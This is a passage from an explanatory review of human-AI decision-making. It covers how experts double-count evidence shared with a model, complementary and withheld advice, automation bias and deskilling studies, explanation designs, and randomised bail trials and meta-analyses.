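| 8 | 0.091 | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.084 |
| 12 | 0.091 | 0.077 | 0.078 | 0.075 |

The weakest model makes the doctor's decisions slightly worse, because its one new clue helps less than counting the other three twice hurts. With the middle model, the doctor and model together do better than either alone (complementarity). With the strongest model, the clinic would do slightly better using the model alone, although a doctor who combined the evidence perfectly would still improve on it.

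Amin and colleagues give formulas for the points where one regime changes into the next. Advice improves on the doctor alone when

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

which is 5.5 clues in this example. The right side is zero or negative when the overlap is 50% or less, so any model then helps, however weak. The model alone beats the advised doctor when

τ_A > [τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))] / 4λ

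which is about 11.9 clues here. If the overlap were only 25%, the model would need about 27 clues before automation became the better choice. Advice is never the best arrangement when the overlap exceeds

½ + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_H))

or about 95% for this doctor. The clinic should then use the doctor alone until the model has more than 10 clues, and the model alone after that.

They conclude that automation eventually wins as models improve, unless people learn to use advice better. This depends on the model being able to keep gathering clues. Suppose that two of the doctor's ten clues come from the bedside and can never reach the model. If the overlap stays at 75%, the eight clues that the doctor and model can share are three quarters of the model's total, so the model can never have more than about 10.7 clues. It needs 11.9 to overtake the advised doctor. In this theory, all clues are also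 equally informative, but one decisive fact, such as a broken leg, could be worth more than many ordinary clues.

### Advice for cases where the expert is unsure

Reducing the overlap is another way to prevent double-counting. Amin and colleagues suggest training models to predict what people miss, and Moehring makes a similar suggestion in the interview. Such a model might score worse on a benchmark, because its training would focus less on cases that people already handle well.

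McLaughlin and Spiess tested a simple version of this idea with 1,083 people in an online hiring game. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants, some good and some bad. The participant saw the role each applicant wanted, the algorithm received the applicant's personality type, and neither had the other's information. All engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Someone who used either the role or the personality type alone, and used it perfectly, would be right 76% of the time.

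The *predictive* algorithm recommended whatever was right most often for a personality type across all roles. The *complementary* algorithm did the same but left engineers out of the calculation, since participants already knew to hire them. The two gave different advice only for personality type E. At least half of all type E applicants were good, so the predictive algorithm recommended hiring them. Most type E applicants who were not engineers were bad, so the complementary algorithm recommended rejecting them. Two other algorithms added a *triage* rule and gave no recommendation for personality types for which the participant's knowledge of the role was a better guide.

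| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Predictive | 76.2% |
| Predictive with triage | 78.8% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |
| Complementary with triage | 80.1% |

Participants with the predictive algorithm did no better than the algorithm alone. Those with the complementary algorithm did better than either people or the algorithm alone, even though that algorithm would have been no more accurate than the predictive one if everybody had followed it. The complementary algorithm helped because participants often overruled it when it recommended rejecting an engineer. A perfectly rational person would have done best with the last algorithm in the table, making one mistake in 25. Real participants did slightly worse with it than with the simpler complementary algorithm, though the difference could be due to chance.

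The general principle is that advice matters only where it changes a decision. McLaughlin and Spiess borrow a method from economics for studying people who are offered a treatment and may not take it up. Let A be what the manager would do without a recommendation (1 for hire and 0 for reject), and let C be 1 if the manager would follow one. The value of recommending that the manager hire an applicant with record x depends on

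E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x, A = 0, C = 1 ]

This is the average benefit of hiring the applicants whom the manager would reject without the algorithm's advice but hire with it. An algorithm that averages over all applicants with that record estimates a different quantity.

This was easy to apply in the game because the designers knew exactly how role, personality and quality were related, and participants could see a chart of the relationship throughout. A real employer would have to use past decisions to learn where its managers go wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess show how to train an algorithm on those mistakes, assuming that people are more willing to take advice in cases they handle badly. That assumption seems reasonable when people know they are unsure, but it fails for an expert who is confidently wrong, who may need the advice most and be least likely to take it.

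In the clinic, the same principle is a reason to give no advice about profile A. Suppose the doctor follows half of the model's recommendations, chosen at random. A model trained on the old files recommends treating nobody in profile A and everybody in profile B. Survival would be 0.745 in profile A and 0.75 in profile B, or 0.7475 overall, hardly better than the doctor's overall 0.745 without the model. If the model gave recommendations only for profile B, survival in profile A would stay at 0.79, and overall survival would be 0.77. Withholding some recommendations may also lead the doctor to rely more on the others. McLaughlin and Spiess cite work by Noti and Chen, who found that people relied more on advice when they did not receive it in every case.

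### Withholding advice and keeping the decision

Agarwal and colleagues calculated which chest X-rays should go to the model, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the model's prediction. If radiologists combined evidence perfectly, every case worth a radiologist's time should go to one who sees the prediction. Given how radiologists actually behaved, that was rarely the best choice. When a missed diagnosis was serious enough, the best plan involved a radiologist in 51% of cases, and in most of those the radiologist worked without the prediction. Compared with leaving every case to an unassisted radiologist, the most accurate plan made better decisions and saved about $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient. These figures would change if training taught radiologists to use the predictions better.

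An organisation may also have reason to withhold information from an expert who combines evidence perfectly but has different goals from its own. Suppose a hospital wants to treat only patients whose chance of disease is above 75%, while its doctor treats anyone above 50%. The model gives half of the patients a 30% chance and the other half 60%. If the doctor sees these figures, the doctor will treat the second group, which the hospital does not want. If the doctor sees only the label "below 75%" for everyone, the doctor cannot tell the groups apart and treats no one, because the average chance is 45%.

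Ruqing Xu (2024) shows in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* that the most informative algorithm is not always best for the organisation, and that the organisation should hand a decision to the expert only if it would choose the same action as the expert after seeing the expert's private information. When the organisation and the expert want different things, requiring a human to always decide can make the decisions worse by the organisation's standard.

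If the hospital and the doctor agree that treatment is justified at 75%, the vague label can only do harm. Suppose a bedside sign triples the odds of disease. It should raise a 60% chance to 82%, which justifies treatment, and a 30% chance to 56%, which does not. A doctor who has only the label would put both patients at 71% and treat neither. The doctor may overrule the advice because of different priorities or because the doctor knows something the hospital does not, and the overruling looks the same either way. The hospital should therefore find out which is true before it hides anything.

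### Confidence that suits the expert's own

Most advice comes with a probability, which developers usually try to calibrate. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) show in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that calibration may not be enough for an expert who has information the model lacks. The invented example below has 200 patients, 50 in each of four groups.

| Doctor's own view | Model gives 40% | Model gives 60% |
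|---|---|---|
| Not worried | 30% are ill | 20% are ill |
| Worried | 50% are ill | 100% are ill |

The model is calibrated, since 40 of the 100 patients in the first column are ill and 60 of the 100 in the second. But among the patients the doctor is not worried about, those to whom the model gives the higher probability are less likely to be ill. This could happen if the model relies on a blood marker that both the illness and a harmless drug raise, and the doctor is not worried about patients who have mentioned taking the drug.

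If treatment is justified above 25%, the best policy is to treat only those of these patients to whom the model gives 40%. Few doctors would discover this rule, because people expect a higher probability to mean a higher risk. *Human-aligned* confidence removes this reversal by requiring that when the model's confidence or the expert's rises, and neither falls, the true chance does not fall by more than a small tolerance. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that an expert can then find a best policy that never places less trust in a higher figure. Their tests on four tasks with human judgments suggested that better-aligned confidence may also lead to better decisions.

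A developer can achieve this by calibrating the model separately for each level of the expert's confidence. In the example, the model would give 30% and 20% for the patients who do not worry the doctor, and 50% and 100% for the others. The clinic would have to record the doctor's view before showing the advice, as it does with an intended action. The new figures already include the doctor's view, so a doctor who adjusted them for the same worry would count it twice.

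### What to put on the display

An expert who sees only "80%" or "100 units" has to guess what evidence the number is based on. The display should list the information the model received, name the important facts it did not receive, and explain how to adjust for them. The planner's screen might read, "Forecast: 100 units, based on past sales, price and season. Promotions are not included. If there is a promotion, add the extra sales you expect from it."

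The instruction on how to adjust is probably the most important part. The radiologists counted the X-ray twice even though they knew that their model used only the X-ray. Participants in the forecasting experiments improved most when the intervention taught them to change the forecast only for what they alone knew. For the patient with the X-ray and the bedside sign, the doctor would start from the model's 80% and adjust only for the sign, without having to work out how much their own reading of the X-ray overlaps with the model's. The sign halves the odds, so 4 to 1 becomes 2 to 1, or 67%, which is correct.

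This method is limited because a doctor who notices something on the X-ray that the model missed has new information too, even though both saw the same image. The adjustment also has to account for what the model already used. If patients with the X-ray finding it used usually have the bedside sign as well, the sign adds less information than it would alone. A clinic with enough records can estimate the right adjustment and show the result on the screen, for example, "if the sign is present, 67%".

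The display also has to change whenever the model does. If the shop starts giving its model the promotion calendar, the forecast will rise to 140. A planner who still sees the old note will add another 40 and order 180.

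## Detecting and limiting over-trust

Even a good display cannot guarantee that experts will use a model's advice well, so an organisation also has to measure how they respond to it. It is better to record the expert's first answer, show the advice, record the final answer, and later compare all three with the truth than to measure how often the expert agrees with the model, because the expert may have held the same view already. The comparison shows how often experts changed a right answer to the model's wrong one (a *harmful switch*) or a wrong answer to the model's right one (a *helpful switch*).

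### Counting the switches

Suppose a doctor makes 100 yes-or-no diagnoses in this way. The doctor never changes an answer that the model agrees with.

| First answer and advice | Cases | Final answer matches the model | Final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Doctor wrong, model right | 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Doctor right, model wrong | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 4 | 0 |
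| Total | 100 | 84 | 74 |

The model's advice raised the doctor's score from 72 to 74, but the model alone would have scored 84. The doctor gave up a right answer in 9 of the 12 cases where only the model was wrong, and accepted only 11 of the 24 useful corrections. The totals don't show either problem. The doctor agreed with the model in 84 cases and the model was right in 84, so a manager who saw only these two figures might conclude that the doctor trusted the model about as much as it deserved.

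*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures that keep these errors apart:

relative AI reliance = helpful switches / all cases where only the model was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / all cases where only the person was right

Here they are 11/24 = 46% and 3/12 = 25%. A low first figure indicates under-trust, and a low second figure indicates over-trust.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 10 used an older approach, which looks only at the advice and the final answer. That approach would count the doctor as over-relying on the model in 13 of the 16 cases where the model was wrong, even though the doctor would have been wrong anyway in 4 of those 13. Recording the first answer also has a drawback, because committing to an answer may make people think harder. Over-trust may therefore be worse in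 ordinary use than in the measurements.

### When following wrong advice is reasonable

A doctor can reason correctly and still make a harmful switch. In the example, the doctor and the model disagree in 36 cases, and the model is right in 24 of them. A doctor who cannot tell which 24 should follow the model every time. That would produce 12 harmful switches, the largest possible number, but also the best available score, 84.

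Now suppose the doctor has seen a bedside sign in 14 of the 36 cases, and the doctor's first answer is right in 11 of those 14 but in only 1 of the other 22. The doctor should keep the first answer when the sign is present and follow the model otherwise. This would give 60 + 11 + 21 = 92 right answers and avoid most of the 9 harmful switches.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates how often a person follows the model from whether they do so in the right cases. It defines the *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the model's answer, and compares it with that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information. In the example, the ideal level is 22 out of 36 and the doctor's is 20 out of 36, so by this definition the doctor relies on the model slightly too little, despite accepting most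 of its harmful advice.

The framework also splits the loss by cause. The doctor falls 18 cases short of the ideal 92. Somebody who followed the model in only 20 disagreements, but chose them as well as possible, would still get about 90 right. So about 2 of the 18 cases are lost by following the model too rarely, and the other 16 by following it in the wrong cases. This doctor needs help recognising when the bedside sign should outweigh the advice, and telling them to trust the model less would not fix the problem.

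### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for it in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image was shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggested ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

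| Radiologists | Number | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are large, but they don't show how many right answers the radiologists gave up. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not test the radiologists without the AI, so some of the 12 mammograms may have been harder. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was simulated, so the figures cannot be applied directly to practice. The study is also weak evidence about experts with private information, because a real AI could read the same images as the radiologists.

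*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless as a possible aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience seems to have protected readers better here than in the mammography experiment, though each group made only 30 such readings with the AI.

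Advice can also affect what an expert looks at. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median cancer detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. They also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. Wrong advice may therefore stop experts from gathering the evidence that would have shown it was wrong.

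Language models pose a similar risk. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

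The 14-point difference probably understates the effect on a doctor who read a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases contained no error and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the model. But the comparison group had good advice rather than no advice, so part of the difference may be help that the group given errors never received, rather than harm from following those errors. GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, but the researchers planted the errors themselves, so the trial is mainly evidence about how doctors respond to wrong recommendations, however rare these have become.

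### A glitch at a child-welfare hotline

Experts at work sometimes correct a model much better than these experiments suggest. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, staff saw a risk score from 1 to 20 that a model calculated from government records. They could search those records too, and they had the information from the call, which the model lacked.

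A technical fault made some of the model's inputs appear as zero, so the hotline displayed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with staff decisions on 11,802 reports, some of which predated the tool. If staff had blindly followed the displayed scores, reports with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated, whether or not that score was correct.

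Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than displayed, compared with about 30% of the rest. These choices seem to have been good. Of the investigated families, more than half of those with underestimated scores were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff were less reliable at correcting scores that were too high. Reports with the highest scores carried a label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating them. Staff investigated reports that should not have had this label less often than labelled reports overall (57% versus 66%), but they still investigated most of them.

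The hotline staff could correct for a wrong score without realising it was wrong, because they could hear a worrying call or find a family's history in the records and act on that. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these staff had learned to make the decision before the tool existed. In the mammography and language-model experiments, by contrast, participants worked on test cases and had no caller to listen to or patient to examine. The hotline results therefore suggest that experts can resist wrong advice when they have independent evidence and know how to use it.

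The comparison with the laboratory is inexact because most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones, while the experimenters chose errors that mattered. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, and nobody recorded what staff would have decided without a score, so the number of harmful switches is unknown.

### Loss of skill

Over-trust affects the case at hand, but regular use of a model may also weaken the expert's ability. That would be especially harmful where the combination depends on something only the expert can notice. Suppose the clinic's doctor gets out of practice and makes the right choice for 70% of profile A patients instead of 80%. Survival in profile A falls from 0.79 to 0.76, and 15 more of every thousand patients at the clinic die, even though the model is as accurate as before.

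The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible polyps. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software, before and after their clinics introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

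A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the software caused this fall, because other things may have changed at the same time, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients. Once the software was available, the colonoscopies done without it may also have differed from those done with it. The result is a reason for concern, but a comparison with similar doctors who never used the software would have been stronger evidence.

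*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 13 Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres before they had AI software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
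| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards than before. Both studies may be right, because Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using the software for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. Their trial could also have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The trial did not count smaller polyps, and it had no separate control group, so ordinary learning over many months could have hidden some decline.

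Two other studies are evidence against lasting harm. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without the software stayed steady over three years. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that using the software during initial training improved trainees' later work, though they followed only six doctors.

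An organisation can keep its experts in practice by having them do some cases unaided, but this can lead to more errors. If the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had done one colonoscopy in ten without the software, they would have missed larger polyps in about 8 more patients per thousand. None of these studies tested whether such practice prevents a loss of skill.

### Explaining the advice

Showing the expert why the model gave its answer can increase over-trust, although it is the most obvious remedy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations with 1,626 people who judged the tone of beer and book reviews or answered questions from a law school entrance test. The people and the AI had the same text and were about equally accurate. In every condition, people with the AI did better than either alone, but explanations did not significantly improve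 results over showing only the AI's confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law school questions. People followed the AI somewhat too often, but this accounted for little of the loss. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, as with the doctor in the table. Explanations did not significantly reduce that part of the loss.

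More recent results are mixed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised the share of appropriate responses by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, so explanations did not make them better at spotting errors.

Step-by-step explanations did better in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment with 101 American radiologists. The radiologists diagnosed 20 cases using scans and a short description, which GPT-4 had also received. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a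 short justification, hardly helped. When the top diagnosis on that list was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer 63–80% of the time, compared with about 25–31% in the other two AI groups.

Some of the benefit may have come from better advice rather than better explanations. The step-by-step version was right in 80% of cases, the bare diagnosis in 75%, and the top diagnosis on the list in 65%. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference, although this left out the cases where it could have helped most.

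*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help because they seldom let people check whether the answer is correct. A radiologist can check the claim "there is a mass in the left kidney" against the scan. It is harder to check an answer using highlighted words in a beer review, because they show what influenced the AI but not whether it was right. Explanations also take time to read, and a fluent one may make a wrong answer more convincing.

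### Making the expert think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried changing when people see the advice. In their online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI, which sometimes made mistakes, suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

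These three designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and explanation immediately, though people still accepted some wrong suggestions in cases they would have got right alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't, so an organisation should check whether they help the staff most prone to over-trust.

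Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice doesn't always improve their decisions. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Their accuracy was not clearly different when they made a prediction before seeing the AI's. An early answer can also lead to under-trust if the expert is reluctant to abandon it. But unlike the other measures, asking first records what the expert intended to do before the advice can influence it.

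An extra step that takes 30 seconds on each of 100 scans would add 50 minutes to a radiologist's day, so an organisation could reserve it for decisions where an error would be serious.

### Showing uncertainty and withholding advice

Warning the expert when advice may be wrong takes less time, but the evidence for it is also mixed. Raees and Papangelis cite an experiment in which showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect. In the meal experiment, showing uncertainty was less effective than making people think first.

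A stronger warning worked in a 2026 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and a rating averaged from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

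This evidence is stronger than most because it comes from a randomised trial with doctors. The warnings probably helped because they added a second opinion, which a model's statement of its own confidence does not provide. But other models may catch planted errors more easily than a model's natural mistakes, which they might share. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them helped. If the traffic light is wrong, it could make doctors distrust correct advice or trust wrong advice even more.

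An organisation can go further and show no advice where the model is weak. The child-welfare tool did this for the 7.5% of reports that had too little information for a score. Withholding some of the predictive algorithm's recommendations also helped in the hiring game described earlier. However, the expert also misses any good advice that is withheld. Suppose the doctor in the table gets no advice on a group of cases that contains 6 of the 9 harmful switches and 3 of the 11 helpful ones. The doctor's score rises from 74 to 77, but 3 patients who would have been diagnosed correctly are now misdiagnosed. If the organisation chose the wrong group, the score could fall.

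### Training with known errors

General training is not enough to prevent over-trust, since the doctors in the 2025 trial had taken a 20-hour course and still did worse with flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. More specific training could have experts practise rejecting bad advice on old cases where the trainer has planted some, then show them which advice was wrong. None of the trials above tested this directly.

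The main risk of training with practice cases is under-trust. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on *algorithm aversion*, in which people relied on an algorithm less after seeing it repeat a mistake, and some preferred human judgment even when they had clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. Practice cases could have the same effect if they contain far more errors than real work does. In the table, the model is right in two thirds of disagreements. If it were right in only half of them during training, the doctor might decide that its advice was useless and keep every first answer. The doctor would then get 72 cases right, compared with 84 by following the model.

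Whoever trains experts to use the model should tell them how often it is wrong in real use. It would also make sense to plant errors that experts can detect using information the model doesn't see, such as advice that contradicts a sign visible at the bedside. Doctors can learn to catch these errors, whereas errors that nobody could have recognised would only teach them to distrust the model.

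## Testing the combined system before and during use

Fewer harmful switches are a good sign, but they don't show that the incumbent and the model do better together than either would alone. To find out, an organisation has to compare the incumbent alone, the model alone, and the two together on the same kind of cases. The benchmark is whichever of the first two does better. When the clinic's model advised the doctor about every patient, for example, survival rose from 0.745 to 0.7475, but this was still below the 0.75 that the model reaches alone.

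A combined system that outperforms the incumbent can be worthwhile even if the model would do better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls an improvement over the human alone *human augmentation* and notes that it can be a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Where automation is possible, an organisation that tests only against the incumbent may end up paying an expert whose input makes the results worse than the model's own.

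D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that an organisation can run a model on any past case to see what it would have recommended. But the records can't show how the expert would have decided that case with the model's advice, so measuring the effect of advice usually takes a trial.

### Showing the advice in a random half of cases

The simplest trial would have three groups, including one in which the model decides alone, but few courts would allow that. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how much can be learned from a trial with two groups, in which a human makes every decision and chance determines whether they see the model's advice.

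The main obstacle to testing is selective labels, since nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have come to court. In the invented example below, each group has 1,000 defendants, and the model would release 650 of them. A judge can err by releasing somebody who then misses court or by detaining somebody who would have come.

| Judge's decision and its result | All, no advice | All, with advice | Model would release, no advice | Model would release, with advice |
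|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, came to court | 560 | 605 | 490 | 535 |
| Released, missed court | 140 | 145 | 60 | 75 |
| Detained | 300 | 250 | 100 | 40 |

Per thousand defendants, judges with advice made 5 more wrong releases and released 45 more people who came to court. Because the groups were random, both should contain about the same number of people who would come to court if released. The judges with advice must then have needlessly detained 45 fewer of these people, whatever the total is, so advice prevented 40 errors per thousand defendants. If a needless detention does ℓ times as much harm as a wrong release, the change in harm is 5 − 45ℓ, so advice reduces harm when ℓ is above one ninth.

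The model alone decided no cases, but the trial still limits how many errors it could have made. Of the 650 people it would release, at least 75 would miss court, because that many did so in the second group, and at most 115 would, because 535 came to court. The model alone would therefore make between 0 and 80 fewer errors than judges without advice. With data from only the group without advice, the range would have been from 110 fewer errors to 90 more.

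In this example, advice clearly helps the judges, who make 40 fewer errors with it. The model alone might make anywhere from 0 to 80 fewer, so the trial can't show whether judges with advice do better than the model alone. The range narrows when judges release more of the people whom the model would release. An analyst can use the same data to estimate a range for another model, even one that did not exist during the trial, if the records contain its inputs.

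The method assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be false if judges told defendants their scores. It also assumes that advice in one case doesn't change decisions in the next. A judge who learns from the advice may also decide better in cases without it, and the trial would then understate the benefit. In the clinic, patients have a recorded outcome whether or not they receive treatment, so comparing survival with and without advice is enough to measure its effect.

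### Bail decisions in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues used this method on their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The model was the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula that uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release without payment. The judge also had other information, such as the police officer's statement about the arrest and what the defence lawyer said about the defendant's family and job (Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025, in a talk also titled *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*).

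The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge was not shown it, and in 25% when the judge was. The judge therefore paid some attention to the recommendations, but they did not significantly change the number of errors.

The formula alone would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did, and its overall error rate for new violent crime was also significantly higher. This is partly because of where its designers set the cut-off. The formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge without advice imposed it in 25%. Only about 5% of defendants went on to commit a new violent crime, so almost any stricter rule would make more errors overall, even if it ranked defendants better. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, which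 may help explain why their results favoured the algorithm.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the best rule was to show the recommendation only for defendants with high scores on all three risks, but this lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, also imposed more needless bail than the judge when it decided from the same facts as the formula. A newer model might use those facts better, but it would still lack the police statement. The results are interim and cover about 40% of the cases in the trial.

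### What other experiments have found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They report the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. A positive number means the combination did better.

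| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better side alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content such as text | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
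| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last two rows show the largest difference. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds, and with the AI's help they scored 69% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that people may correct a model less when it is much better than they are, a problem they call the "dominance trap".

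We can learn little from these averages about experts with private information. Vaccaro and colleagues recorded many features of each experiment, such as the type of data and whether the AI explained its answers, but not whether people had information that the AI lacked. There may have been few experiments where they did, since *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* cited just four in 2022 as evidence that people can combine such information with AI advice. The house-price experiment with photographs was also of this kind, and it found complementarity.

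Most of the experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that only 10 had told participants the right answers during the task. Compared with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, the combination had an average effect of +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. When the AI also explained its answers, the effect was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. The evidence is tentative because none of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. But it suggests that experts who soon learn how their cases turned out may use advice better than the participants in a typical experiment.

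A newer review, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. The researchers used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). Results were better where people and the AI handled different parts of a task, though other features of those experiments may explain this. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed mistakes by the agents. A bigger limitation is that only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, and the rest cannot show whether the person was needed.

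### Overrides at work

Experts at work are more likely than participants in an experiment to know something the model doesn't. When they override the model, they may be using that knowledge, making a mistake, or responding to outside pressure. Researchers have tried several ways to separate these causes.

The bail study described earlier compared judges with the algorithm at equal release rates. Angelova and colleagues found that one in ten judges beat the algorithm, and that these judges were both more accurate and fairer than it was.

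Pressure also affects how judges use advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They soon returned to their usual decisions, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright thinks this may be because the recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, a judge may find it easier to defend releasing someone who later commits a crime if the algorithm recommended it. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of how much judges know.

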